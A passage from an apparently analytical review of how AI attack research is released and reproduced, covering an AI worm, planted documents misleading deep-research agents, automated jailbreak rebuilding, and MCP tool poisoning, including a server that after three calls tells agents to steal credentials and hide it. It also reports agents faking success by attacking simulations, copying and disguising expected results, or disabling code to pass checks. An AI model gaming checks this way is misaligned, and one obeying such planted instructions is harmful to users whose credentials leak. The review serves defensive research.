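Outside experts mostly criticised the test network. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026), Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University called the work just a lab demonstration on a network full of easy targets, and thought even basic monitoring could flag some of the worm's activity. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University objected to the suggestion that the worm could attack almost any device, because any device running vulnerable software is open to attack in theory. He still thought academics should study such threats before criminals build them.

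Guan and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the experiment tests how the agent reasons about individual flaws and does not show whether the agent could find rare weak machines or survive active defences. The disagreement is mainly about how to describe the result to the public.

David Lie of the University of Toronto called the study a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Lie was not directly involved but works at the same university as researchers who were, and the paper thanks Lie for feedback. The comment is therefore an informed opinion rather than an independent check.

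Criticism of the secrecy itself is harder to find. Some appears in shscs911's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, a mostly pseudonymous comment thread on the forum Hacker News (unrelated to The Hacker News). One commenter joked that the code would go to "qualified researchers who pinky swear" not to leak it. The joke has a serious point, because a copy can't be recalled once it is online, even if the recipient signed a usage agreement. This is another reason to let visitors run the worm in the lab before sending it to anyone.

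Another commenter asked why the worm needs a language model, when a simple program could try every known attack on each machine. The team answered that some weaknesses, such as badly set permissions, differ from machine to machine and have no ready-made attack. This is plausible, but the main text doesn't report a test of a conventional scripted worm on the same network. The more machines such a worm reached, the less the language model would appear to contribute.

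Anyone could run this comparison with the test environment alone. They could also add monitoring or well-protected machines, in response to Agee's criticism, and test how another attack agent performs. Security courses already use deliberately vulnerable machines as practice targets, so releasing 33 more would add little risk. The test environment is the most useful part the team could share without helping attackers much, and they don't need to wait for a journal to release it.

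### Related experiments

No one has published an independent replication of the worm experiment. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models might soon be able to copy themselves onto smart devices. According to Vennavally-Rao's *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (2026), Papernot thought the new part was Anthropic's demonstration that several cheap devices can share the work of running one model. That demonstration extends the idea of an AI worm but does not test the Toronto team's numbers.

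Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, is closer. It describes agents that break into a machine through a flaw in a web application and set up a working copy of themselves there, including the model. Palisade names the models it tested and links to its source code on GitHub. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts on a single A100, a type of GPU the Toronto team also used. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% when copying a Qwen model.

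Palisade's tests support the claim that an open model on one GPU can break into a machine and copy itself, and readers can examine the code. The tests cannot confirm the worm's 61.8% figure, because they covered four classes of web flaw, while the worm attacked a network of different systems.

Palisade's release also affects the marginal risk of releasing the worm. Code for an agent that copies itself was already public when the worm paper came out, so there was little reason to keep that basic ability secret. The Toronto program can also handle many kinds of machine and coordinate copies across a network. An attacker would still have to build those parts, so the team was right to concentrate its secrecy on them.

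### Six interviews and no answer key

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had particular people to protect. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with some identifying details removed. Li tested whether language models with web search could identify any of the 125 scientists interviewed. Of the 24 interviews that appeared to mention a published work, Li linked six to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee.

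Li withheld the code, tools, detailed prompts and step-by-step procedure, and did not name the models, so other researchers cannot repeat the work exactly. Because the interviews are public, another team could write its own prompts, but it would have trouble comparing its results with Li's. If it linked eight interviews to publications, nobody could tell whether Li's six were among them.

Without an answer key, the result depends on Li's judgment. The models rated their confidence "very high" in seven cases, and Li checked these by hand and rejected one. Anthropic received a few examples to verify, but the reply Li describes addresses the participants' consent, not whether the matches were right.

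Li had good reason to keep the identities secret. Some of the scientists criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills, and publishing a list would do the harm the paper warns about. A trusted third party, such as an ethics board at another university, could hold the list and tell a second team how many of its matches agree with it.

The reason for hiding the prompts is weaker. Li thinks publishing the paper adds limited risk because the tools are widely available and the attack takes no special skill. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. If a few plain-language prompts are enough, a motivated person can write them, so withholding Li's version mainly stops people who would try the attack only if they could copy it. That may have some value when the victims are real, but other researchers also need the prompts to find out which safeguards failed.

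Li writes that open reporting lets others reproduce and measure the threat under controlled conditions, but the paper offers no way to request the withheld material. Li refuses to release it publicly but does not rule out sharing it privately. The paper gives no criteria for access and no date by which to expect a reply.

### When the documents are the attack

Release decisions are different again when the attack consists of text. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted misleading documents among the search results of deep research agents, which search the web in several rounds and then write a long report. The abstract links to code on GitHub, and the paper names the agent software and the models. Repeating the experiment also requires the 125 documents that make up the attack, five for each of 25 questions.

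The documents are also necessary for the scoring. The team measures the damage to a report as

PRISM = Σ infected(c) · w(c) / Σ w(c)

where the sums run over 30 claims c taken from the report. The weight w(c) ranges from 4 for a checkable fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole subject. The value of infected(c) is 1 if the claim matches one made in the planted documents and 0 otherwise. To decide this, the scoring program compares the report with ten claims from each planted document, or 50 claims when all five are in use.

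Without the documents, the evaluation code would therefore not be enough to reproduce the reported score of 26.4%, or to confirm that the team's defence lowered the score from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten of the questions. Other researchers could write their own documents and test the defence on them, but as with any reimplementation, a smaller improvement would be hard to interpret.

Someone could post the 125 documents online to mislead agents, but each set promotes one false or slanted account of one subject. The procedure for writing them carries more risk because it works for other subjects. A person still has to plan the argument and review each draft, so the procedure saves a propagandist only some of the work. As with Zhao and colleagues' servers and generator, others need the finished examples to check the result, and the team could share those under restricted access even if it kept the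 generating scripts private.

To allow an exact re-run, the team would also have to save the original search results and share them with the planted documents. Those documents competed with real web pages returned by a search service, and the same search will return different pages later. The saved pages are of no special use to an attacker, though copyright may prevent the team from publishing them in full.

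## Rebuilding an attack from the paper's text

Withholding attack code protects people only if others would struggle to write it themselves. Coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help, have made writing such code much easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a paper about a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety rules) and produces code that carries it out. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks, taking an average of 28.2 minutes each. It could also consult the original code for 22 of them, but had only the paper for the other eight.

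### A planner, a coder and an auditor

The system divides the work among three agents, each running on a different company's model. The planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification that covers the steps of the attack, the settings and the exact wording of any prompts. The coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) turns the specification into a program and tests it until it runs. The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) then compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it. If a step is missing or different, the auditor sends the coder a list of corrections. The two agents repeat this until the auditor accepts the program or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

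The system then runs the attack under the paper's conditions, with the same target model and, where feasible, the same way of judging success. If the success rate is more than ten percentage points below the published one, another coding agent looks for the cause and tries once to fix it.

Rebuilding an attack took from 3 to 96 minutes. These times depend on a library that Fang and colleagues wrote beforehand to handle common jobs such as contacting models and recording results. On average, 82.5% of the code behind each attack came from the library. Someone without it would need longer, but the team has put its code on GitHub. The team acknowledges that the system could help people misuse known attacks by reducing the work needed to run them.

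The quality of the plan matters most for complicated attacks. When the team switched the planner to Kimi K2.5, the success rate of one complicated attack fell from 100% to 46%, while that of a simple attack rose slightly. Removing the planner only reduced the complicated attack's success rate to 94%, so the attack worked better with no plan than with Kimi K2.5's. All three of the original models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

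### What the authors' code added

To measure the value of released code, the team rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the authors' repository. The agents read the repository but did not run it, so both versions are reimplementations. The average success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the repository. The original papers had reported 77.0%.

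These averages don't quite fit the gains that the team lists for the individual attacks:

(5.3 + 5.2 + 10.1 + 34.8 + 48.6) / 5 = 20.8

The paper reports an average gain of 19.8 points. Its main results include each attack's rate with code, and subtracting the gain gives the rate from text alone.

| Attack | Original paper | Rebuilt from text | Rebuilt with code | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
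| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 5.3 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 10.1 |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% | 34.8 |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% | 48.6 |
| Average | 77.0% | 66.3% | 87.1% | 20.8 |

The averages in the table do differ by 20.8 points, so the mistake is probably in the paper's printed averages. It is too small to change the conclusion.

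The repository helped most with attacks that need a lot of supporting code. EquaCode is little more than a prompt template, and its rebuilt program has 118 lines, compared with 1,385 for GTA. According to Fang and colleagues, the repositories mainly supplied details that the papers had left out, such as default settings and output formats, and did not reveal new attack methods.

When rebuilt from the text alone, three of the five attacks matched or beat their published success rates, counting ABJ, which fell 0.3 points short. Someone who only wanted a working attack would have had little use for the code. Even GTA, which fell furthest below its published rate, succeeded about half the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

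The with-code versions often did better than the originals, which is also a failure to reproduce them. The rebuilt SATA-MLM scored 20 points above its published rate of 68%, partly because it was better at retrying after a failure. A researcher who wanted to check the published rate would still have to run the original program.

The average gain is probably higher than it would be for a typical attack. The team chose some of the five attacks because the versions rebuilt using the repositories had beaten the published rates by the widest margins.

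### The eight attacks without code

Across all 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the originals on average. This difference is small because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Individual gaps range from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it, and the average size of a gap, ignoring direction, is about six points.

The system had no usable repository for eight of the attacks. Their gaps (the rebuilt rate minus the published rate) are mostly negative.

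| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt from text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordGame | 96.4% | 95.7% | −0.7 |
| WordGame+ | 91.9% | 93.0% | +1.1 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| AIM | 94.0% | 88.0% | −6.0 |
| PUZZLED | 86.7% | 79.2% | −7.5 |
| MAJIC | 94.5% | 86.0% | −8.5 |
| TRIAL | 73.0% | 75.0% | +2.0 |
| HILL | 92.0% | 87.8% | −4.2 |

These gaps add up to −35.6 points, and the gaps for the 22 attacks with code add up to +43.3:

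text only: −35.6 / 8 = −4.45

with code: 43.3 / 22 = +1.97

all 30: (43.3 − 35.6) / 30 = +0.26

The calculation uses the success rates because three of the gaps printed in the paper (for QueryAttack, RTS-Attack and TrojFill) don't match the rates beside them. The overall average of 0.26 does follow from the rates.

The difference of about six points may not come from having the code, because the two groups contain different attacks. The eight text-only attacks had an average published rate of 90.0%, compared with 81.8% for the others, so they had more room to fall and less to rise. In three of the eight original studies, people judged whether an attack had worked, while Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o. They made no such change for the 22 attacks with code. Authors who release their code may also develop different kinds of attack from authors who don't.

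The system made the extra repair attempt only when an attack fell far short of its published rate, never when it far exceeded it. This also pushes the average gap upward and makes the overall figure of 0.26 look better than it should.

The text-only attacks came slightly closer to their published rates than the attacks with code did. Their average absolute gap was 5.2 points, compared with 6.2. The five-attack comparison is better evidence for the effect of code because it compares each attack with itself, although its sample is small and hand-picked.

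### Attacks on real software

A researcher can test a jailbreak with little more than access to a model, but testing an attack on a web application also requires the right version of the application, and often a database and a user account. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave agents the source code and a description for each of 80 known web vulnerabilities. The agents had to set up each application and write an attack that triggered the flaw. The best combination of agent and model succeeded on 18 of the 80 (22.5%) with three tries.

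It did best on flaws in JavaScript libraries, which need little setup, and reproduced five of eight. It failed on all 12 SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a database query. When the team told the agents exactly where each flaw was, the best combination wrote attack code that ran without errors for 70% of the vulnerabilities, but the code triggered the flaw in only about a fifth of them.

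Logging in was a major obstacle. In a separate test on 12 SQL injection flaws, the same combination triggered 67% of them when the researchers supplied a login token, 50% when they told it to log in by itself and 8% when they gave it no login information. The researchers barred the agents from using a browser and limited each full attempt to 60 minutes and $5, so the results may understate what the 2025 models could do.

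Newer systems do much better on web applications. In *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built TAILOR, which runs mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It starts from a CVE number (a known flaw's identifier in a public catalogue) and any public information about the flaw, then sets up accounts and other necessary data before attempting the attack. It reproduced 93 of 157 web vulnerabilities, or 59.2%, in at most three tries. Newer models explain only part of the improvement, because the two studies tested different flaws and TAILOR could use a browser and spend up to $10 on each vulnerability.

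The TAILOR results also give a rough idea of how much published attack code helps. Among the 174 vulnerabilities with full catalogue entries, TAILOR reproduced 64.5% of those with a link to a proof of concept and 53.1% of those without one. A gap this large would appear by chance more than one time in ten even if the links made no difference. Flaws with published proofs of concept may also be easier to reproduce for other reasons. Like Zhao and colleagues with their malicious servers, the TAILOR team has promised to release its complete program "upon acceptance".

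Building the environment is still the main problem, accounting for 52 of TAILOR's 88 failures across web and other software. The problem is worse for firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers. In *ReproBench*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the CVE numbers of 30 firmware flaws. Each model had three tries at each flaw, and only 8 of the 150 model-flaw pairs succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced one of the 30. It had a general-purpose agent program instead of one designed for the task, and it also had to find the right firmware and make it run without the device.

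In 45.3% of the firmware runs, the agent built a simulation of the vulnerable software and attacked that instead. A researcher who trusted the agent's report could mistake this for a successful reproduction.

Agents do far better when someone else prepares the software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In the most widely reported version of the test, an agent receives the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw. The best score rose from about 20% when the test came out to 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a 90.0% success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex in February on CVE-Bench, a set of prepared web applications, although a faulty success check had inflated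 some earlier results.

A strong model may not need a description of a flaw to build an attack. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview recent security patches, which show what a software maker changed to fix a flaw. The model built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches, even though the Windows source code is not public. Its first proof of concept for Windows took 31 minutes (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026). An academic paper that explains an attack step by step usually reveals more than a patch does.

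Anthropic restricted access to that model, but this kind of restriction doesn't last long. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that find and fix software flaws, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months on security tests. The review found no sign in the public records that attackers were moving faster. Since 2022, the typical delay between a flaw being published and being listed as exploited has stayed between two and five days. Attackers may not be using these systems much yet, or the records may miss the attacks that use them.

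### What easy rebuilding changes

If an agent can rebuild an attack from a paper in half an hour, keeping the code private gives little protection. Other researchers can use the same agent, so they also have less need for the original code. Authors who withhold their code can't argue both that releasing it would be dangerous and that readers can easily write their own, because attackers could easily write it too.

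However, if an attack is easy to rebuild, that weakens the case for withholding the code more than the case for releasing it. An attacker only needs an attack that works, while a researcher checking a result needs to know that the rebuilt attack is the same as the original. Suppose a company tests a defence against the text-only version of GTA and the attack's success rate drops from 51% to 10%. The company still wouldn't know how well the defence works against the original, which succeeded every time. The text-only version of SATA-ELP beat the published rate by six points, and without the original code nobody could tell whether the published figure was too low or the rebuilt attack was stronger.

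For simple attacks, this favours releasing the code. When an attack is complicated, withholding the code slows attackers down more, but other researchers also have more trouble rebuilding the attack, so restricted access makes more sense.

Released code is also useful for developing new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote programs to search for text that makes a model produce a chosen output. Some agents started with the code and results of 33 earlier methods, while others had only one method and internet access. Each program was scored by its loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce the chosen output. With Claude Opus 4.6, the best loss was 0.12 for the full collection and 2.12 for the single method. The collection included past results as well as code, so the code may not explain the whole difference.

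One of the new methods succeeded in every test against a model trained to resist planted instructions, while the best earlier automated method had succeeded in 82%. The researchers argue that developers should at least test their defences against attacks agents design this way. A large collection of attack code helps developers test more effectively, but it also helps attackers. Publishing such a collection, or a system that produces one, therefore deserves more caution than publishing the code for one simple attack.

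Authors who want to keep an attack from spreading have to withhold details from the paper's text as well as the code. Guan and colleagues left out parts of the worm's design along with its code. Most jailbreak papers withhold less. The planner in Jailbreak Foundry copies prompts word for word from the paper, so authors who print their full prompts have already released most of a simple attack, even if they keep the code private.

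Before publishing, authors could ask a coding agent to rebuild the attack from the draft, without the code, and measure how well it works. If the rebuilt attack works about as well as the original, withholding the code would protect almost nobody. If it works much worse, comparing the two would show which missing details matter, and the authors could decide whether to add them. A poor result would be reassuring only for a while, because a newer model might succeed with the same draft.

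### From prompts to servers

Jailbreak Foundry handles only text attacks on models, and attacks that don't fit its library still need manual programming. We therefore can't judge directly from its results how easily an agent could rebuild a malicious MCP server.

Servers that carry the attack in their code should be easy to rebuild. Most are short programs, and Huang and colleagues wrote their own and matched Zhao and colleagues' results. A coding agent could probably write one from a one-paragraph description, so withholding the original would do little to stop an attacker.

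Tool poisoning is more like a jailbreak because the attack depends on wording. If a paper shortens the tool description, an agent rebuilding the attack has to invent the rest. To reproduce the published success rate, it would also need the host's system prompt, which made a large difference in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

The worm is more like the attacks on real software. To repeat that experiment, a team would also need the vulnerable network, and TAILOR's failures suggest that an agent would have trouble building it. But a criminal wouldn't have to build a test network, because the target machines are already running. Setting up an environment is therefore a bigger obstacle for researchers than for attackers, which is another reason to release the worm's test environment.

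## An audit of released attack code

Released code saves other researchers the work of rebuilding an attack. But it may not run, or it may report success when the attack failed. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) measured both problems in papers that use language models to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Chen preregistered the study, setting the questions, samples and tests before running the code.

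The search covered January 2023 to August 2026 and produced 104 papers. Of these, 59 (57%) had a publicly accessible artifact. Two others had links that worked when Chen first looked but expired before Chen could download the files. Both links pointed to a website that hosts anonymous copies only during peer review.

### Four levels and two controls

Chen distinguishes four levels that an artifact can reach:

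- *available*: anyone can download it
- *runnable*: it completes its intended work on a clean machine, either unmodified or after repairs to the surrounding software only
- *signal-producing*: the run gives some sign of success, such as a crash or a printed message
- *confirmed*: the sign matches the specific vulnerability and disappears under two control conditions

Chen ran 18 of the 59 artifacts. Ten worked unmodified, and one more worked after Chen installed missing software. Such fixes took at most about two minutes. The other seven failed, often because they lacked a proper list of required software or relied on outside services and datasets. In total, 11 of the 18 (61%) worked, but with so few artifacts the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 83%.

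The controls are necessary because a crash or a success message can have causes other than the vulnerability. In the first control, Chen repeats the run with a harmless input. If the script still reports success, the attack didn't cause it. In the second, Chen runs the attack on a patched version of the software. If the attack still "succeeds", it didn't depend on the vulnerability. A script that always prints a success message fails both controls, while an attack that crashes the program through an unrelated bug fails only the second.

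### 102 published attack scripts

Chen applied the controls to a benchmark from *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025). The paper's program gives a language model a flaw's public catalogue entry and has it write the attack, the software environment and the tests. Lotfi and colleagues reported success on 71 of 102 flaws and published the scripts, including the failed ones.

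In 58 of the 102 cases, the script contained the identifier of a different vulnerability from the one named on its folder. Chen found that some of these scripts also tested the wrong flaw. This is more serious than a wrong identifier alone, which could be a harmless copying mistake. One such script is in the folder for CVE-2023-25668, a flaw in the machine-learning library TensorFlow that Lotfi and colleagues use as their worked example. Chen doesn't report how many of the 58 scripts tested the wrong flaw.

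The published verdicts predicted little in a pilot of 20 cases. Without repairs, three of the ten attacks listed as successes gave a sign of success, and so did three of the ten listed as failures. Outdated Linux package sources, code that didn't compile and defects in the scripts caused most of the failed runs. Some of these attacks may have worked in 2025 and stopped working since.

Chen then made 87 runs, which together with the pilot covered the whole benchmark. In 34 of them there was a sign of success. Chen had written down beforehand what each vulnerability should do, and 23 of the 34 signs matched. Chen's list of outcomes allows a fuller breakdown:

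| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The sign did not match the vulnerability | 11 |
| It matched, but also appeared on the patched version | 12 |
| It matched and was absent on the patched version, but appeared with a harmless input | 2 |
| It matched, but a control was missing, failed to build or did not apply | 7 |
| It matched and passed both controls | 2 |
| Total | 34 |

Two cases therefore met the strictest standard, and at most nine would if all the unresolved cases met it too. One of the two is a flaw in the web framework Beego. Version 2.3.5 puts an attacker's text into a web page unchanged, while version 2.3.6 first converts it into a harmless form. As expected, the attack worked on 2.3.5 and failed on 2.3.6.

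Across the benchmark, Chen reached a verdict on the patched version for 30 cases, including four from the pilot that are not in the table. The attack script still reported success in 20 of them. Chen also tried harmless inputs in 19 cases. Seven scripts reported success, nine correctly did not, and three produced no usable result.

These results can be used to check the scripts' own success messages. In ten of the 30 cases, the sign disappeared on the patched version, and a success message had appeared in six of those. In the other 20 cases, the sign persisted, and a success message had appeared in 11.

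sensitivity = 6 / (6 + 4) = 60%

specificity = 9 / (9 + 11) = 45%

Sensitivity is the share of genuine signs of success that the script detected, and specificity is the share of false signs that it did not report as a success. Random guessing would give about 50% for both, so the messages were nearly worthless as evidence. The figures cover only cases that gave some sign of success, because Chen didn't test the patched version in the others.

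### A test that crashed the fixed version

The clearest example involves OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The real vulnerability, CVE-2020-1967, lets a malformed message crash a program while it is setting up an encrypted connection. OpenSSL's developers fixed it in version 1.1.1g.

The published script ran without repairs and crashed the vulnerable version, as the vulnerability should. Chen then ran the script on version 1.1.1g, which also crashed.

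The script called a function inside the library directly and passed it an empty value, which can crash any version. It never sent a malformed message. The stated purpose, in a code comment, was to "simulate vulnerability". The script was available, ran, and produced the right kind of signal, but readers could learn nothing from it about CVE-2020-1967.

Lotfi and colleagues knew about this risk. They told the model not to write a simulated version of the vulnerable function, added a step to check that it hadn't, and warned that the model could still "simulate" success. The agents that attacked firmware in *ReproBench* made a similar mistake by building their own imitation of the vulnerable software.

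Releasing the scripts was still useful, because otherwise nobody could have found the mistake and the figure of 71 successes would have gone unchallenged.

### How far the audit can be trusted

Chen is the paper's only author, and deciding whether a crash or message matches a vulnerability takes judgment. Chen says that papers were selected by "dual screening", but names no second person. Chen also calls the results exploratory, because the planned statistical tests require cases from many papers and Chen has finished auditing only one of the 42 in the pool. Nearly all the case-level figures describe a single team's scripts, so they can't be used to estimate how often attack code in general fails on patched software.

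The figure of 20 out of 30 is also uncertain. Chen chose five pilot cases for the patched-version test because they were feasible, and four of them failed it. Without those four, the figure is 16 out of 26, or 62%. The bigger problem is that some of the "patched" versions used outdated Linux package sources that no longer offered a fix. That software may still have been vulnerable, in which case a successful attack was the correct result. Chen includes these cases in the 20 but doesn't say how many there are. The OpenSSL case doesn't have this problem, because Chen names the fixed version.

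Chen also misreads one column of the benchmark's documentation as showing that the team never checked the expected effects of most of its successes. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the column records whether a person checked by hand when the automatic tests couldn't. The team did have automatic tests, but the audit found that many of them were bad.

Chen has only begun to audit other benchmarks. Chen ran one official solution from CVE-Bench, the set of prepared web applications mentioned earlier, and it failed the benchmark's own test. The public release includes official solutions for only 1 of the 40 challenges, so outsiders will have trouble checking whether the other 39 work as intended.

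### Controls for a malicious server

Researchers studying malicious MCP servers can replace the harmless input with the same server minus its payload. In a tool poisoning experiment, they would delete the harmful instruction from the tool's description and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose an agent opens a private settings file in 12 of 15 trials with the poisoned description and in 9 of 15 without the instruction. The attack success rate is 80%, but the instruction adds only 20 percentage points because the agent opens the file 60% of the time anyway. When the attack is in the server's code, removing the payload should reduce the success rate to zero, and any remaining success is probably a scoring mistake.

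The patched version is harder to replace because a software patch fixes a known flaw, and nobody has a complete fix for tool poisoning. A host with a defence is the obvious substitute, but if the attack still succeeds there, the defence may be weak or the scoring may be wrong. The team can separate these explanations by also running the attack where the harm is impossible, for example after deleting the private file. Scoring by actual effects also helps. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned MCP tools, counts an attack as successful only if the expected effect, such as a new file or an outgoing data transfer, occurs in an isolated test system.

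A control is useless if the scoring program scores it by different rules. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found this mistake in their own earlier experiment, which gave agents either clean or poisoned descriptions of MCP-style tools. The program could record an attack only if the description was poisoned, so all the recorded attacks came under the poisoned descriptions, which made the evidence look strong. When an agent used two tools exactly as the user had asked, the program scored this as harmless in the clean condition and as a successful attack in the poisoned one.

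Ahmed and Abbas scored the records again without telling the program which description the agent had received. Of the 70 records it had first labelled as attacks or attempted attacks, 58 showed ordinary, authorized behavior. Three real leaks of a protected note and one unauthorized message remained. All four incidents involved poisoned descriptions, but all came from just one of the four models tested.

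The experiment met all the usual requirements for a reproducible study, including fixed code, complete records and identical results on every repetition. Ahmed and Abbas write that reproducibility "made the error exactly reproducible". The repetitions also made the study look much bigger than it was, because its 10,200 runs contained only 180 different requests.

Their test for this mistake keeps the recorded behavior the same, changes the label from "clean" to "poisoned" or back, and scores the record again. If the score changes, the scoring is invalid. Other researchers can run this test with only the logs and the scoring program, neither of which needs to contain a working server. Researchers who withhold their attack code could therefore still publish enough to rule out this error.

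Tests of defences also need harmless servers as controls. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence on 76 malicious servers, including ten from Song and colleagues' repository. The defence cut the number of those ten that succeeded from six or seven, depending on the model, to an average of one or fewer. Public code made this comparison possible. With Qwen3-235B, the defence stopped all ten but also flagged 29% of the harmless servers in the study. With GPT-4o mini, it stopped nine and flagged about 2%, so a test on malicious servers alone would have favoured Qwen3-235B.

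*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) uses a control that works like a placebo. It deals with well-meant servers that pass untrusted input to dangerous operations, and its defence adds a warning about the specific flaw to the tool description. The attack success rate was 56.6% without a warning and 6.7% with the correct one. With a warning about the wrong flaw, it was 9.9%. About 94% of the improvement therefore came without identifying the flaw correctly:

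(56.61 − 9.89) / (56.61 − 6.69) = 0.94

Without the wrong warning, readers would naturally have credited the part of the system that identifies flaws. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) instead varies the server, running the same kinds of attack against ordinary and hardened versions of three servers.

### When the model disappears

None of these controls help once the model is withdrawn. Companies regularly withdraw old versions of their commercial models, and researchers can't keep a copy. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to have complete artifacts, but only five of those could run. After repeating each experiment up to 30 times, the researchers partly reproduced two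 of the five studies and failed to reproduce the other three.

Withdrawn models affected five of the 18 papers. Missing files and unspecified software versions affected six each, but another researcher can sometimes fix those problems. In one study of automatic code summaries, most experiments used a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. The team trying to reproduce the study could repeat only a comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably with a newer version than the original. The study's method still helped slightly for Java, but for Python and PHP it did worse than the simpler method it was supposed to improve.

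Leaving out the model version causes similar trouble. A study of translating Python programs into other languages reported a 79.9% success rate for GPT-4 without giving the exact version. Angermeir and colleagues used the June 2023 version and got 46% to 55%. They also had to assemble the software environment themselves, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the model version.

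Even a successful reproduction can be weak evidence. One of the two partly reproduced studies used GPT-3.5 to detect vulnerabilities in code. In one configuration, the published share of correct alarms was 75.2%, which fell within the 50% to 82% range the team observed. Almost any plausible figure would have fallen within a range that wide.

The problem is likely to grow. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 177 language-model papers from one of the two conferences. The share that used only commercial models rose from 12.5% in 2023 to 26.7% in 2025, while the share that used only open models fell from 68.8% to 26.7%.

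Companies also train newer models to resist known attacks, so an old attack may fail on a new model even if the original result was correct. Testing at least one open-weight model avoids this problem, because the model can stay available for as long as someone keeps the files. Two of Song and colleagues' five models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B, are open-weight. For the other three, saved responses would at least let readers check the scoring after the models are gone.

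### Language models as artifact reviewers

Checking artifacts takes so much work that researchers have begun to automate it. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann et al., 2026) presents a toolkit for security conferences. A language model reads the paper and its instructions and estimates whether the code will run. An agent then tries to install and run it. The team compared the toolkit's results with those of researchers who had tried the same artifacts by hand.

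The two steps together gave the right verdict for 72% of 126 papers. However, 74% of those artifacts hadn't run for the human researchers, so a rule that rejected every paper would have been right slightly more often. The published percentages imply that the reading step rejected only six of 130 papers, and three of those six had runnable code.

The agent was more useful, setting up 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run and logging what went wrong with the others. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. During development, an agent also proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would run without errors, a problem that a stronger model wouldn't necessarily solve. Heye and colleagues changed the instructions to prevent this and leave the final decision to human reviewers.

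*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) guards against such shortcuts more systematically. Its agent, Artisan, must write a script that regenerates a results table from a paper's artifact, so that people can inspect and run the script. In early tests, agents copied the expected numbers, and one encoded them to hide the copying. Artisan therefore sees the table with its results blanked out, and a second model checks how the script obtained its numbers.

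Artisan reproduced 44 of 60 tables, averaging $0.45 and 48 minutes per table. For 20 of the 44, the script only processed saved raw data without repeating the experiment. When Baek and Pradel removed the check on the method, the number of scripts that merely copied results rose from 2 to 21. The project also found 20 errors in the papers or their artifacts.

Most agent attack studies would not have qualified for this test. Baek and Pradel excluded artifacts that need commercial models or graphics processors, and they confirmed by hand that all 60 tables were reproducible.

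Matching a published table also can't show that the table is right. An agent that reproduced Lotfi and colleagues' results exactly would again count the OpenSSL crash as a success. Having the agent run the controls would be more useful. Chen built many of the patched versions by changing a version number, and a coding agent could do that for every case in a benchmark. The agent should work on an isolated machine, because research artifacts can contain security flaws of their own.

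## Whether published attack code is misused

On August 10, 2026, someone used a GitHub account to send 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) in 74 minutes. Most would have connected a project to an MCP server called productivity-suite, which offered to format and summarize text but also contained hidden instructions for stealing credentials. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, describes the campaign. The server resembles a research demonstration that had been public for 16 months, so the campaign could have reused published attack code.

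### A server that waits

The server counts each client's tool calls and behaves normally for the first three, so a reviewer who tries the tools once or twice sees nothing wrong. After that, it starts returning tool descriptions and prompts that instruct the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user.

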